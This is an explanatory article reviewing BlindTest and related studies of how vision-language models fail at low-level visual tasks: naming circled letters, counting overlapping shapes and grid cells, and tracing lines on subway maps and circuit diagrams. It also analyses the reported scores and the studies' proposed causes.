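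The four models averaged 79.36%, compared with 5.77% for picking a letter of the string at random. Always answering "e" would score 9.6%, because "Acknowledgement" contains three of them. Both baselines are so low that, unlike in the circle task, they hardly affect the interpretation of the scores.

*Appendix for: Vision language models are blind* (2024), which accompanies the conference version of the paper, has the scores for each string:

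| | "Acknowledgement" | "Subdermatoglyphic" | Random string | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.22% | 64.42% | 81.25% | 74.23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.67% | 74.02% | 79.17% | 83.29% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.22% | 68.14% | 60.83% | 72.06% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.11% | 94.10% | 77.92% | 87.88% |
| Mean | 88.06% | 75.25% | 74.79% | 79.37% |

Open models did much worse. InternVL-2 was the best of them at 57.69%, and the largest LLaVA-OneVision reached 44.71%. Qwen published only overall BlindTest scores for newer models, so they do not show how much models have improved on this task since 2024.

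Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues report that the models averaged 13 points better on "Acknowledgement" and 0.46 points better on "Subdermatoglyphic" than on the random string. They suggest that familiarity with a word helps the models make educated guesses. The advantage varies widely between models. GPT-4o did best on the random string, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did 5 points worse on "Subdermatoglyphic" than on random letters. The strings also differ in length and capitalization, so the comparison does not isolate familiarity. Scrambling the letters of each word would have been a cleaner control.

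Knowing how a word is spelled cannot tell a model which letter is circled, since every letter is circled equally often. It can help the model identify a letter that it has located but cannot see clearly. The letter "q" provides some evidence for this. In the random string, Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes read the circled "q" as "g". In a side experiment with five more English words, it scored 100% on "question", so it must have named the "q" correctly every time in a word whose spelling rules out "g".

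The four models averaged 86.43% on those five words. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that short words without repeated letters are easier, citing 90.36% for "question" and 79.86% for "civilization". But the highest average, 91.67%, was for "tournament", which is longer than "question" and repeats two letters. Claude 3 Sonnet's 62.50% also lowered the average for "question", on which GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored 99 or 100%.

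### Neighbours and invented characters

When the models were wrong, they most often named a letter next to the circled one. In "Acknowledgement", Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "e" for the circled "m" 20.83% of the time. The "m" has an "e" on both sides, so naming either neighbor gives the same wrong answer. The model answered "t" for "n" 27.08% of the time and made no other error on that letter. Only the second of the word's two n's is next to a "t". If 27.08% is the rate for both n's combined, the model misread the second one more than half the time. These percentages cannot come from 12 answers per letter, so they are probably from the earlier set of images.

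Other answers were characters that the string does not contain, such as "9", "n" and the copyright sign for "Subdermatoglyphic". Many of these may come from reading a letter and its oval as one character. An "a" in a ring looks like "@", which Gemini 1.5 Pro often answered, and a "c" in a ring looks like the copyright sign. Similarly, GPT-4o often answered "o" when the circled letter was "l", "y", "p" or "c". The "o" in "Subdermatoglyphic" isn't next to any of those letters, so GPT-4o was more likely reading the oval itself as a letter.

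Accuracy was about the same for both prompts, so the second prompt's use of the word "character" can't have mattered much overall, even though it might seem to invite answers like "@".

### More space between letters

To test whether closeness caused the errors, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues put one, two or three spaces between neighbouring letters and asked the same questions. All seven models in this experiment improved, whereas larger canvases had made little difference in the line and circle tasks. With three spaces, Claude 3 Sonnet gained about 21 points and reached 92%, GPT-4o gained 13, and the largest LLaVA-OneVision rose from 46% to 72%, far ahead of a version with the same encoder and a much smaller language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score at 95%.

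GPT-4o gained 11 points on "Acknowledgement" and 21 on "Subdermatoglyphic". Its average gain was 13, so it must have gained 7 or 8 on the random string, which would put all three strings at about 85 to 89%. Most of the difference between the strings would then have disappeared when the crowding was removed.

Spacing may also have helped because a word with three spaces after every letter no longer looks like a word, so a model may be more likely to process it as separate letters. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the purely visual effect of the letters being farther apart.

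Claude 3.5 Sonnet's remaining 5% consisted of 40 errors, which Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues sorted into three kinds:

| Error | Cases | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a neighbouring letter | 12 | The model connected the oval to the wrong position |
| Reading the oval as part of the letter, such as "@" for "a" | 13 | It found the right place but did not separate the mark from the letter |
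| Answering "g" for "q" | 15 | It found the right place but misread the letter's shape |

Of the three test strings, only the random one contains a "q", and it has no "g", so a model that answers "g" for a circled "q" cannot be naming a letter from elsewhere in the string. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 40 errors, at an error rate of 5%, imply about 800 answers, or about 15 for each of the 52 letters in the three strings. It made 15 errors on "q", so it probably got that letter wrong every time or nearly every time.

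Neighbour errors therefore made up less than a third of the remaining errors, or about 1.5% of all answers. Extra space between letters probably would not fix the other two kinds, because it doesn't move the oval away from its own letter or make a "q" look less like a "g".

### The binding problem

In psychology and neuroscience, "binding" means joining the features of one object, such as its colour, shape and location. The binding problem is how a visual system does this for several objects at once without mixing up their features. When people have to judge a scene too quickly to attend to each object in turn, they sometimes see illusory conjunctions, such as a red square in a picture that contains a green square and a red circle.

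In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) argue that vision-language models make errors for the same reason. They explain this by comparing two ways to represent objects. A conjunctive code has a separate representation for every combination, so 8 colours and 8 shapes require 64. A compositional code reuses the same 16 features for all objects. It needs fewer representations and handles new combinations easily, but with several objects in view, the system also has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape.

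Researchers tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on visual search, a classic psychology experiment. In one version, the models looked for a green circle among red ones and were always right, even with 50 distractors. In the other, they looked for a green L among red L's and green T's, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the target. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew.

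In a second experiment, the same models described scenes of 10 to 15 flat coloured shapes. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, groups of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, which could lead a model to report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets.

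In an analogy task with three pairs of objects, GPT-4V identified all the features correctly in 85% of trials when the pairs were in one image, and in 100% when each pair had its own image. This resembles the benefit of spacing out letters, although using separate images changes much more than the distance between objects.

### How well binding explains the letter errors

Campbell and colleagues did not test circled letters, and their measure of interference does not apply well to this task. The models always found a single green circle, so they should also easily locate the oval, which is the only red object in the picture. All the letters have the same colour, and no letter repeats in "Subdermatoglyphic" or the random string, so those strings contain no feature triplets. Only "Acknowledgement" has repeated letters, yet it was on average the easiest of the three. Counting shared strokes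 instead of whole letters might improve the measure, since "b", "d", "p" and "q" have much in common, but it would not explain why the models improved when spaces were added, because spaces leave the strokes unchanged.

A position-based version of the binding account fits better. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied how the open model Qwen2-VL-7B completes a caption that leaves out one of the coloured shapes in a grid. The model's middle layers compute the omitted object's position, and slightly later layers use that position to retrieve its colour and shape. When the researchers swapped the internal position codes of two objects, the model named the other object's colour 93 to 99% of the time.

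To name a circled letter in this way, a model would locate the oval and then retrieve the letter at that position. A small error in the position would produce a neighbouring letter, and wider spacing would make such an error less harmful. The position codes also appear more alike for nearby places, which would make neighbouring letters the easiest to confuse.

Assouel and colleagues also showed that weak position codes cause errors. The codes were weaker, or less distinct, when objects shared features. On four-by-four grids, accuracy was 59% for images whose objects shared many features and 79% for images whose objects shared fewer. When the researchers replaced the weak codes with average codes from the images with less sharing, accuracy rose from 59% to 70%, closing about half of the gap. They do not know why sharing features weakens the codes, and they examined only one model, using well-separated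 shapes instead of letters.

Crowding is a rival explanation. In human vision, letters on either side of a target make it much harder to identify, especially away from the centre of gaze. According to *On the contrast-dependence of crowding* (2020), this happens even when the eye is sharp enough to identify the same letter alone, and people can still detect that a letter is there. *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?* (2017) reports a similar effect in image-recognition networks older than today's VLMs. Networks trained on single characters recognised a target better the farther it was from its neighbour. However, *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019) describes networks that were greatly impaired by a single neighbouring letter, which has only a weak effect on people.

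Wider letter spacing should help whether the cause is crowding or position errors. But the models could spell out the strings with the oval in place, which counts against crowding. They might have known how to spell the English words, but not the random string. If neighbouring letters had made the circled letter unrecognisable, the models should have misspelled that string. The neighbour errors therefore look more like a failure to match the oval to a letter that the model could read. Neither crowding nor this matching failure readily explains why a model would read "q" as "g" when the letters are far apart.

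Evidence from inside the encoder would help settle the matter, but Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues ran their linear probes only on the lines and the two circles. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding in terms of information and measures how much binding information vision encoders retain, both in a single summary vector for the image and in the full set of patch vectors. Applying this measurement to the circled words could show whether the link between oval and letter is already missing from the encoder's output.

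A model's written answer can also show where the error lies if the model has to give positions. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to search scenes of 50 coloured letter shapes by writing down the coordinates, shape and colour of one object after another. Before this training, the model attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, and afterwards it attended to them much less. Unlike a model trained to answer directly, it could also handle scenes with more targets than it had seen in training.

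The model could list the coordinates of each letter and of the oval before naming the circled letter. If those coordinates put the oval over the wrong letter, the model would have made a location error. If they put it over the right letter but the model still named a neighbouring one, it would have had the positions it needed and failed to combine them.

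## Counting overlapping, nested and tiled shapes

Three of the BlindTest tasks ask a model to count interlocking circles or pentagons, nested squares, and the rows and columns of a grid. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had already found that models can count circles that stand apart, so they tested shapes whose outlines cross, enclose each other or coincide.

| | Circles | Pentagons | Nested squares | Grids |
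|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.25% | 20.21% | 55.83% | 39.58% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 29.79% | 1.87% | 65.00% | 36.17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.25% | 24.17% | 87.08% | 39.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.46% | 77.71% | 92.08% | 74.26% |
| Mean | 39.44% | 30.99% | 74.99% | 47.35% |
| Chance | 20% | 20% | 25% | 4.55% |

A model can miscount shapes because it fails to tell them apart, loses track of the count, or recognises something familiar and gives the number that usually goes with it. Overall scores cannot separate these causes, but the wrong answers and several newer experiments can help to do so.

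### Interlocking circles and pentagons

Each drawing has five to nine shapes of the same size, arranged in two rows. Neighbours in a row are slightly apart, while the two rows of circles overlap by half a diameter. The program varied the canvas size, shape size, line width and colouring (all black or random colours), and also flipped every drawing upside down. This produced 240 drawings of circles and 240 of pentagons, with 48 of each for every number of shapes. With two prompts per drawing, each model gave 480 answers for each shape.

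All four models counted five circles correctly at least 83% of the time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues report that adding one circle reduced accuracy to near zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Judging from the overall scores, the drop was less uniform. Excluding the five-circle drawings, GPT-4o must have been right 27 to 31% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 12 to 16%. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong almost every time. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably count even five pentagons.

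When the researchers moved the shapes apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons. It could therefore count to nine, and its errors on the original drawings came from the overlap. Claude 3 Sonnet reached at least 96% on circles and gained 91 points on pentagons, so its original 1.87% is also a poor measure of its ability to count. GPT-4o gained only 22 points on pentagons, which would leave it at about 42%, so it had some other difficulty besides overlapping outlines. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not consistently improve.

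### The Olympic logo

Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly always answered "5" when there were more than five circles. The paper's main text says that this was true of 99.74% of its wrong answers, whereas the appendix gives the same figure as a share of all its answers. The appendix must be right, because the percentages for all four models convert to whole numbers out of 384, the number of answers each model gave for six to nine shapes:

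| Answered "5" for six to nine shapes | Circles | Pentagons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.54% | 5.47% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 64.32% | 5.73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.74% | 10.94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.89% | 10.16% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" 383 times out of 384. Its score of 20.25% corresponds to about 97 correct answers out of 480, and always answering "5" would have given 96. If it had been tested only on drawings of five circles, it would have seemed to count them very well.

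Five of the eight open models, InternVL-2 and four versions of LLaVA-OneVision, scored exactly 20.00% on circles. A model would get that score by always giving the same number from five to nine. The paper does not list these models' answers, but "5" is the most likely one. The same five models scored only 7 to 14% on pentagons.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute the answers of five to the Olympic logo, which has five interlocking rings. The pentagons serve as a control, since a general preference for the number five, or for five shapes in two rows, should have affected the pentagon counts too. Colour should make overlapping shapes easier to tell apart, but only GPT-4o did better on the coloured drawings. Coloured rings look more like the logo, which may be why the other models did not improve.

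Expectation explains which wrong numbers Gemini 1.5 Pro gave better than it explains how often the model was wrong. On pentagons it mostly stopped saying "5", but its score rose by only 4 points. The logo apparently led it to say "5" for circles, but without that influence it might have given another wrong number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 54 more correct answers on pentagons than on circles. It said "5" for six or more circles 22 more times than for six or more pentagons, so the logo could account for at most about two-fifths of the difference.

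### Nested squares

Each drawing has only two to five nested squares, which never cross or touch. On a canvas 1,000 pixels wide, the program draws a large square of random size, then places each further square at a random position inside the previous one, with edges 75% as long. Even the fifth square is almost a third as wide as the first. There are 30 drawings for each number of squares, ten in each of three line widths.

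Nested squares were the easiest of the three layouts, although GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made mistakes with just two or three squares. The most likely problem is separating the shapes, since so few should be easy to count and nested squares do not resemble a well-known logo with a fixed number of parts. Each inner square is 75% as wide as the one around it, so the gaps on either side share the remaining 25% of the width, and random placement can make one of them very narrow. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues did not test spacing for this task, so the effect of those narrow gaps is unknown.

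The open models complicate that explanation. The best 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision scored 87.07%, level with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its half-billion-parameter counterpart has the same type of encoder but a much smaller language model, and it scored 20.42%, below chance. If the smaller model fails to separate the squares, the failure probably occurs after the encoder.

### Rows and columns

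Each grid in BlindTest has three to ten rows and three to ten columns, and the two numbers differ by at most one. Each of the 22 possible combinations appears on three canvas sizes and with two line widths. Half of the grids are empty, and the others have a random English word in every cell. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected models that do well on questions about scanned documents to count the rows and columns easily.

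| | Empty grids | Grids with words | Rows correct | Columns correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.13% | 53.03% | 65.54% | 58.42% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 25.00% | 47.34% | 42.19% | 74.65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.51% | 52.27% | 52.95% | 58.50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.84% | 88.68% | 82.64% | 90.54% |
| Mean | 34.37% | 60.33% | 60.83% | 70.53% |

Scores are low partly because a model gets no credit unless it counts both rows and columns correctly. If GPT-4o's errors on rows and columns were independent, it would get both right 38% of the time, and its actual score was 39.58%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the expected score is 75% and the actual score was 74.26%. The paper also reports that columns are easier to count than rows. Most of that difference comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, which was 32 points better on columns, whereas GPT-4o was 7 points worse.

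Models were often off by one or two. For an empty grid of four rows and five columns, GPT-4o answered four by four and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered five by five. Confusing lines with columns could explain some answers that are one too high, since a grid with five columns has six vertical lines, but it could not explain answers that are too low.

Putting a word in each cell nearly doubled the mean accuracy without changing the lines or the number of cells. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that tables with text are more familiar from documents. The words also make the cells distinct, whereas in an empty grid a model has to keep its place among identical cells. A model could also read the words row by row and count them as text. The researchers did not test a grid with a plain dot in every cell, which would have marked the cells without making the grid look like a document.

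### Familiar objects with the wrong number of parts

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests familiar grids by adding or removing one row or column on boards for chess, Go, Sudoku and xiangqi (Chinese chess). The paper shares two authors with BlindTest and extends the idea behind the Olympic-logo result to other subjects, including animals with an extra leg, altered brand logos, and flags with a star or stripe too many or too few. The prompts are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

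The five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about a set of unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched common knowledge instead. They counted the legs correctly on 1% of three-legged birds and 2.5% of five-legged mammals. Losing count is unlikely to explain these errors, because the correct answers were only three and five. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when Vo and colleagues masked out the background, so the background helped to trigger the expected answer.

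The effect persists in models from 2026. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of photorealistic images. One image in each pair is normal, and in the other some part has an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models chose the number from four options, with reasoning switched off. Mean accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones.

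People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the alterations were easy to see. Those figures come from a majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes, but those could hardly explain a gap of 48 points.

The usual count made up 77% of the models' errors on altered images, compared with the third expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. It still made up about 74% of errors when the models had to complete a sentence without options. The models gave the usual number in 64 to 67% of answers after a part was removed and 22 to 36% after one was added. Every BlindTest drawing with more than five circles adds rings to the familiar five, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's near-constant "5" was extreme compared with the rate for additions.

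Two changes that should weaken expectation helped only slightly. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy on the altered images by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures had been edited and telling them to count only what they saw raised it by the same amount. Either these changes left most of the expectation in place, or some of the errors have another cause. Accuracy on the altered images also fell as the correct number grew, from 69% for two parts to 20% for seven or more, so difficulty with larger counts probably contributed too.

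### Counting objects that stand apart

Images of plain objects on a white background avoid overlap and give models little reason to expect a particular count. In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 10,800 images of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies, human figures or simplified versions of these, spaced more than 5 pixels apart on a 1,024-pixel canvas. The four stronger of the seven open models they tested averaged 94.94% for one to four objects, 85.56% for 5 to 20, and 52.15% for more than 20.

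The middle figure overstates how precisely these models count. The models chose from a list of options, apparently the 12 quantities used in the test, since the paper lists random-guess accuracy as about one in twelve. The quantities from 5 to 20 are 5, 7, 11 and 18, so a model that counted 12 objects instead of 11 could still pick the right option.

Packing the objects into a smaller area without letting them touch barely affected the stronger models, whose score fell from 77.80% to 77.72%. Together with BlindTest's spacing test, this suggests that interlocking circles are hard because their outlines cross, rather than because they are crowded.

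Some models struggle to give exact counts even when there are few shapes. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) scattered 1 to 10 black dots or coloured polygons on a white canvas. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted 76% of the dot images and 54% of the polygon images correctly. It was within one of the right number for 96% and 82% of them, so most of its errors on dots were off by one. The larger and newer Qwen3-VL-8B got 73% and 70% exactly right. Counting itself is a weakness in these small open models, but not in every model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on separated circles in 2024.

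### From an internal count to a written number

A model may have the information needed for the right count and still write the wrong one. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, which introduced the Go-board probe described earlier, researchers at ETH Zürich trained a small VLM from scratch to control exactly which quantities it had seen. It was trained to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones on a board. It then counted up to 49 stones perfectly but was wrong every time there were more, even though it could still count up to 99 characters.

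The linear probe, trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, recovered the correct number from the encoder's output for boards with up to 120. For 50 to 99 stones, the model was also right more than 70% of the time about whether a board had as many stones as a text had characters. But it could not produce the right number word. It often wrote 49, the largest number it had learned for images, or 5, 6 or nothing at all. When Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly answered five, it also replaced the correct number with a familiar one, but its training data almost certainly included pictures of six to nine objects.

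In Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model, accuracy on small boards fell once there were more than five stones and approached zero by 15, while the probe's count was off by less than 0.1 on average. These boards are harder than Fu and colleagues' images because the model has to ignore white stones and isn't given answers to choose from.

Che and colleagues object that such a probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has done any processing. Each stone on these boards fills exactly one visual token, so the pixels alone reveal where the stones are. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available, but not that the model has counted anything. The ETH Zürich team has stronger evidence from the small model. When they masked the internal vectors of one to five stones, the model's answer fell by exactly the number masked. They ran this test only within the range the model had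 learned to count.

To trace how Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes a count, Che and colleagues made 100 pairs of images that differed in the number of dots, for example three and five, but otherwise had the same layout. While the model processed one image, they replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the other and checked whether the answer changed to the other number. In the early layers of the language model, replacing the vectors of the image tokens changed the answer. From layer 15 this had much less effect, and replacing the vector of the prompt's last token changed the answer instead, with the strongest effect at layer 23. Only 43 of the model's 784 attention heads, which move information between tokens, had much effect on the answer.

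The handover in the middle layers is one place where a correct count could go wrong. Fu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Using probes, they could read the number of objects early in the vision encoder in both stronger and weaker models, but the weaker models lost it toward the end of the language model. They call this evidence correlational because they did not alter the internal vectors to see whether the answers changed.

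None of these three studies examined interlocking outlines, nested shapes or shared edges. On a Go board with one stone per token, a model does not have to determine which arc belongs to which circle. The studies' results are therefore more relevant to GPT-4o's low score for separated pentagons than to Claude 3 Sonnet's errors, most of which disappeared once the shapes no longer overlapped.

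## Following a path through a grid

BlindTest's last task is to count the single-coloured paths between two stations on a simplified subway map. A person would pick a line at one station and follow it through its bends and past other lines to the station where it ends. Reading a transit map, a wiring diagram or a flow chart takes the same skill.

### Subway maps with four stations

Each map has four stations, labelled A to D, one at the middle of each side of the canvas. The program divides the canvas into an invisible grid of 18 by 18 cells. Every station has three starting points, each one cell away from it. To draw a path, the program picks a station and one of its starting points at random and runs a depth-first search. The search moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right, backs up when it gets stuck, and stops when it reaches another station. The program repeats this until every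 station has exactly one, two or three paths leaving it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues made 60 maps for each number of paths, using lines 10 or 20 pixels thick.

Every path has two ends, so a map contains two, four or six paths. The paper's introduction gives a range of two to eight, but eight paths would need 16 starting points and the four stations have only 12 in total. Two thick lines in neighbouring rows are only 8 pixels apart on the 512-pixel canvas, where a cell is about 28 pixels wide, and 37 pixels apart on the 1,024-pixel canvas.

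The researchers asked only about pairs of stations with at least one path between them, so the answer is always 1, 2 or 3.

The four commercial models averaged 48.90% accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.19%, GPT-4o 53.19% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 53.13%, while Claude 3 Sonnet scored 31.11%, slightly below the 33.33% expected from guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 93.33% on maps with one path to 58.33% with two and 22.91% with three.

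Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues define these three groups in two ways. In the main text, the number is how many paths connect the two stations in the question, and in the appendix it is how many paths leave each station. The appendix's definition matches the three sets of 60 maps, and the three scores average to 58.19%, as expected for sets of equal size. If the appendix is right, the correct answer in the first set is always 1, because only one path leaves each station. A model that always answered "1" would get the whole set right, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 93.33% is weak evidence that it followed the lines.

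Always answering "1" would also be correct for any other map where just one path connects the two stations. Such maps should be common, since the paths leaving a station have three possible destinations. This strategy would therefore score at least 33.33% overall, and probably much more, which makes the results of around 53% less impressive.

Claude 3 Sonnet seems to have had the opposite habit. The lowest score on the one-path maps, 20%, must be this model's, because the other three averaged over 50% and got worse as paths were added. It would then have scored about 37% on the more complicated maps. Since it did worst when the answer was always 1, it probably tended to give higher numbers. Both prompts use 3 as the sample answer, which may have encouraged this.

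### Straighter paths and the mix of two skills

In the original maps, the search has a 0.33 probability of continuing straight at each step. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues raised this to 0.6 and then 0.9, which produced paths with fewer turns and crossings. The models did better on average, but their gains varied widely. GPT-4o gained 2 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 30 according to the main text and 27 according to the appendix, which would take it to between 85 and 88%. On the straightest maps with one path, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 99%.

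The researchers concluded that the zigzags and crossings were the main obstacle. But straighter paths are also shorter, so the experiment changed zigzags, crossings and path length all at once.

A larger problem is that the task tests tracing and counting together. A model that gives the wrong number may have lost a line, or followed every line correctly and miscounted. It can also get the right number by missing one path and wrongly including another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could count nine separated circles, so it probably had no trouble counting to three, but the scores alone cannot show this.

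If every path on a map has its own colour, as the task description suggests, a model could also answer without tracing the paths, by listing the colours at each station and counting the matches. Straightening the paths would hardly help such a model, because the colours at each station would stay the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's large gain therefore suggests that it relied at least partly on what lay between the stations.

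### Tracing a wire to its end

*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) adapts the subway task so that it requires no counting. Each image in its Circuit Connections task shows a breadboard with numbered ports, surrounded by 4 to 10 components. The model has to name the component wired to a given port. Wires may cross but never turn at a crossing, a rule included in the prompt.

The task has three versions with different wire colours. In the standard version, each wire is randomly given one of five colours. In the second, every wire has a unique colour, so a model can find the answer by matching the colours at the two ends. In the third, all wires have the same colour, so this shortcut doesn't work. A human evaluator scored 99.5% on the standard version. On the single-colour version, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 27%, where guessing would give about 14%. Almost all the models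 improved when each wire had its own colour, so much of their success seems to have come from matching colours.

Berman and Deng also estimated how distance and crossings affected the odds of a correct answer. These figures, converted from their estimates, are for the three strongest models on single-colour wires:

| | Fall in the odds per crossing | Fall in the odds per 100 pixels between port and component |
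|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 51% | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61% | 65% |

For the other eight models, crossings had no clear effect in this version. Those models may still have handled crossings poorly, since a model that is mostly guessing has little accuracy to lose.

The study's title refers to the broader claim that models cannot combine evidence from distant parts of an image. Berman and Deng distinguish three skills that require this. Circuit Connections tests "smooth visual search", the ability to follow a continuous line. Object Re-Identification tests whether a model can compare two pictures. The first shows an object built from two to six shapes, and the model must decide whether the second shows the same object, which may have been moved, turned or resized as a whole. In half the cases, one of its parts has also shifted. When the parts were connected,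 no model clearly beat the 50% expected from guessing.

In the third task, Visual Scavenger Hunt, the model has to jump between shapes in a grid. Each shape has a label naming another shape, such as "red square", and the model follows the labels for two, three or four steps, then reports the colour of the last shape. Guessing is right about 9% of the time, and only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better. A wrong step often leads to a label for a shape that isn't in the grid, which should reveal the mistake, but the models did not go back and correct it.

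### TraversalBench's ordered markers

When a model names the wrong component in Circuit Connections, its answer does not show where it left the wire. *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) therefore requires the whole route. Each image shows one continuous line made of straight segments, with a small coloured marker, such as a red square or a cyan star, at each end and corner. The prompt gives the starting marker and the total number of markers, and the model lists them all in order. The first wrong marker in the list shows roughly where the model lost the line.

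The researchers varied four things:

| Factor | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Self-intersections | How often the line crosses itself | 0 to 12 |
| Tortuosity | The line's length divided by the distance between its ends | 1 to 9 |
| Markers | The number of coloured shapes to list | 9 to 17 |
| Confounding lines | Grey segments near the line, which the prompt says to ignore | Present or absent |

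The base set has 6,192 images without confounding lines, and a second set has 6,200 with them. The program rejected drawings with overlapping markers, very short segments, or parts of the line that ran too close together without crossing. This makes it less likely that models failed because a drawing was illegible.

Petrova and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Exact match requires the entire list to be correct, while token accuracy is the share of markers named in the right position. On the base set, the results were:

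| | Exact match | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low reasoning) | 82.3% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (automatic reasoning) | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24.5% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 8.2% | 41.9% |

As with the knot diagrams, small error rates add up under exact scoring. Over the 12 steps of a path with 13 markers, Claude Opus 4.6's score would correspond to taking the right step about 84% of the time, and GPT-5.4's to about 98%. Token accuracy can make one slip look like a complete failure, because a model that skips one marker puts all the later ones in the wrong position.

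The study has no formal human baseline. The researchers themselves solved the eight difficult examples printed in the appendix, which shows that people can do the task but not how often they make mistakes.

### What happens at a crossing

In a regression that pooled the models, crossings lowered token accuracy the most, by 15 to 34 points compared with uncrossed paths, depending on the number of crossings. Greater tortuosity lowered it by 2 to 14 points, and additional markers lowered it by 2 to 6.

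Petrova and colleagues found that accuracy was fairly stable just before the first crossing and dropped sharply at the crossing itself. The same happened at the second, third and fourth crossings. In principle, crossings should be easy, because the line bends only at markers and so always continues straight through a crossing. Weaker models had larger drops and often stayed off course afterwards.

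The researchers also checked how often a model had listed every marker correctly up to the first crossing, a stretch of about three markers on average. They compared this with stretches of the same length on paths that never cross:

| | Before the first crossing | Same length, no crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low reasoning) | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.9% | 87.1% |
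| Qwen3-VL 32B | 72.9% | 82.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always reached the first crossing on the right line, so their errors are well described as losing the line at crossings. That description fits the weaker models less well. Claude Opus 4.6 made a mistake before the first crossing in a quarter of the images, and in 13% of the equally short stretches on uncrossed paths.

Most models also did worse before the first crossing than on the matched stretches. This may be because a path with crossings tends to fold back on itself, which puts other parts of the line near its beginning.

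The grey confounding lines reduced accuracy less than crossings did, and more gradually. Accuracy dipped at the first one and kept falling as the model passed more of them. The colour difference and the instruction to ignore grey lines should have made them fairly easy to rule out, so a distracting line in the same colour might reduce accuracy more.

In a separate set of images, the line runs through parallel rows or columns. Models generally did better when the layout progressed from left to right, as in English text. They did worst on columns running from top to bottom and arranged from right to left, the order of traditional Japanese writing. GPT-5.4 had a token accuracy of 98.7% on this set of images, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 63.9%. Between the fewest rows or columns and the most, accuracy fell by about 21 points for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-VL 32B but did not fall for GPT-5.4.

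This reading-order bias does not explain the trouble with crossings. When Petrova and colleagues accounted for whether each path in the main test ran to the left or the right, the estimated effect of crossings changed by only about a point.

### Tunnel vision or a wrong turn

The two studies differ on why models fail to follow a line. Berman and Deng argue that models cannot reliably follow a continuous contour across an image and compensate with cues such as colour and position. Petrova and colleagues share the general concern but point out that many models follow long stretches correctly before going wrong at a crossing or after passing several distracting lines. They suggest that the models fail to recheck the image when the line could continue in more than one way. They did not measure this directly and rely partly on other studies of how models attend to images.

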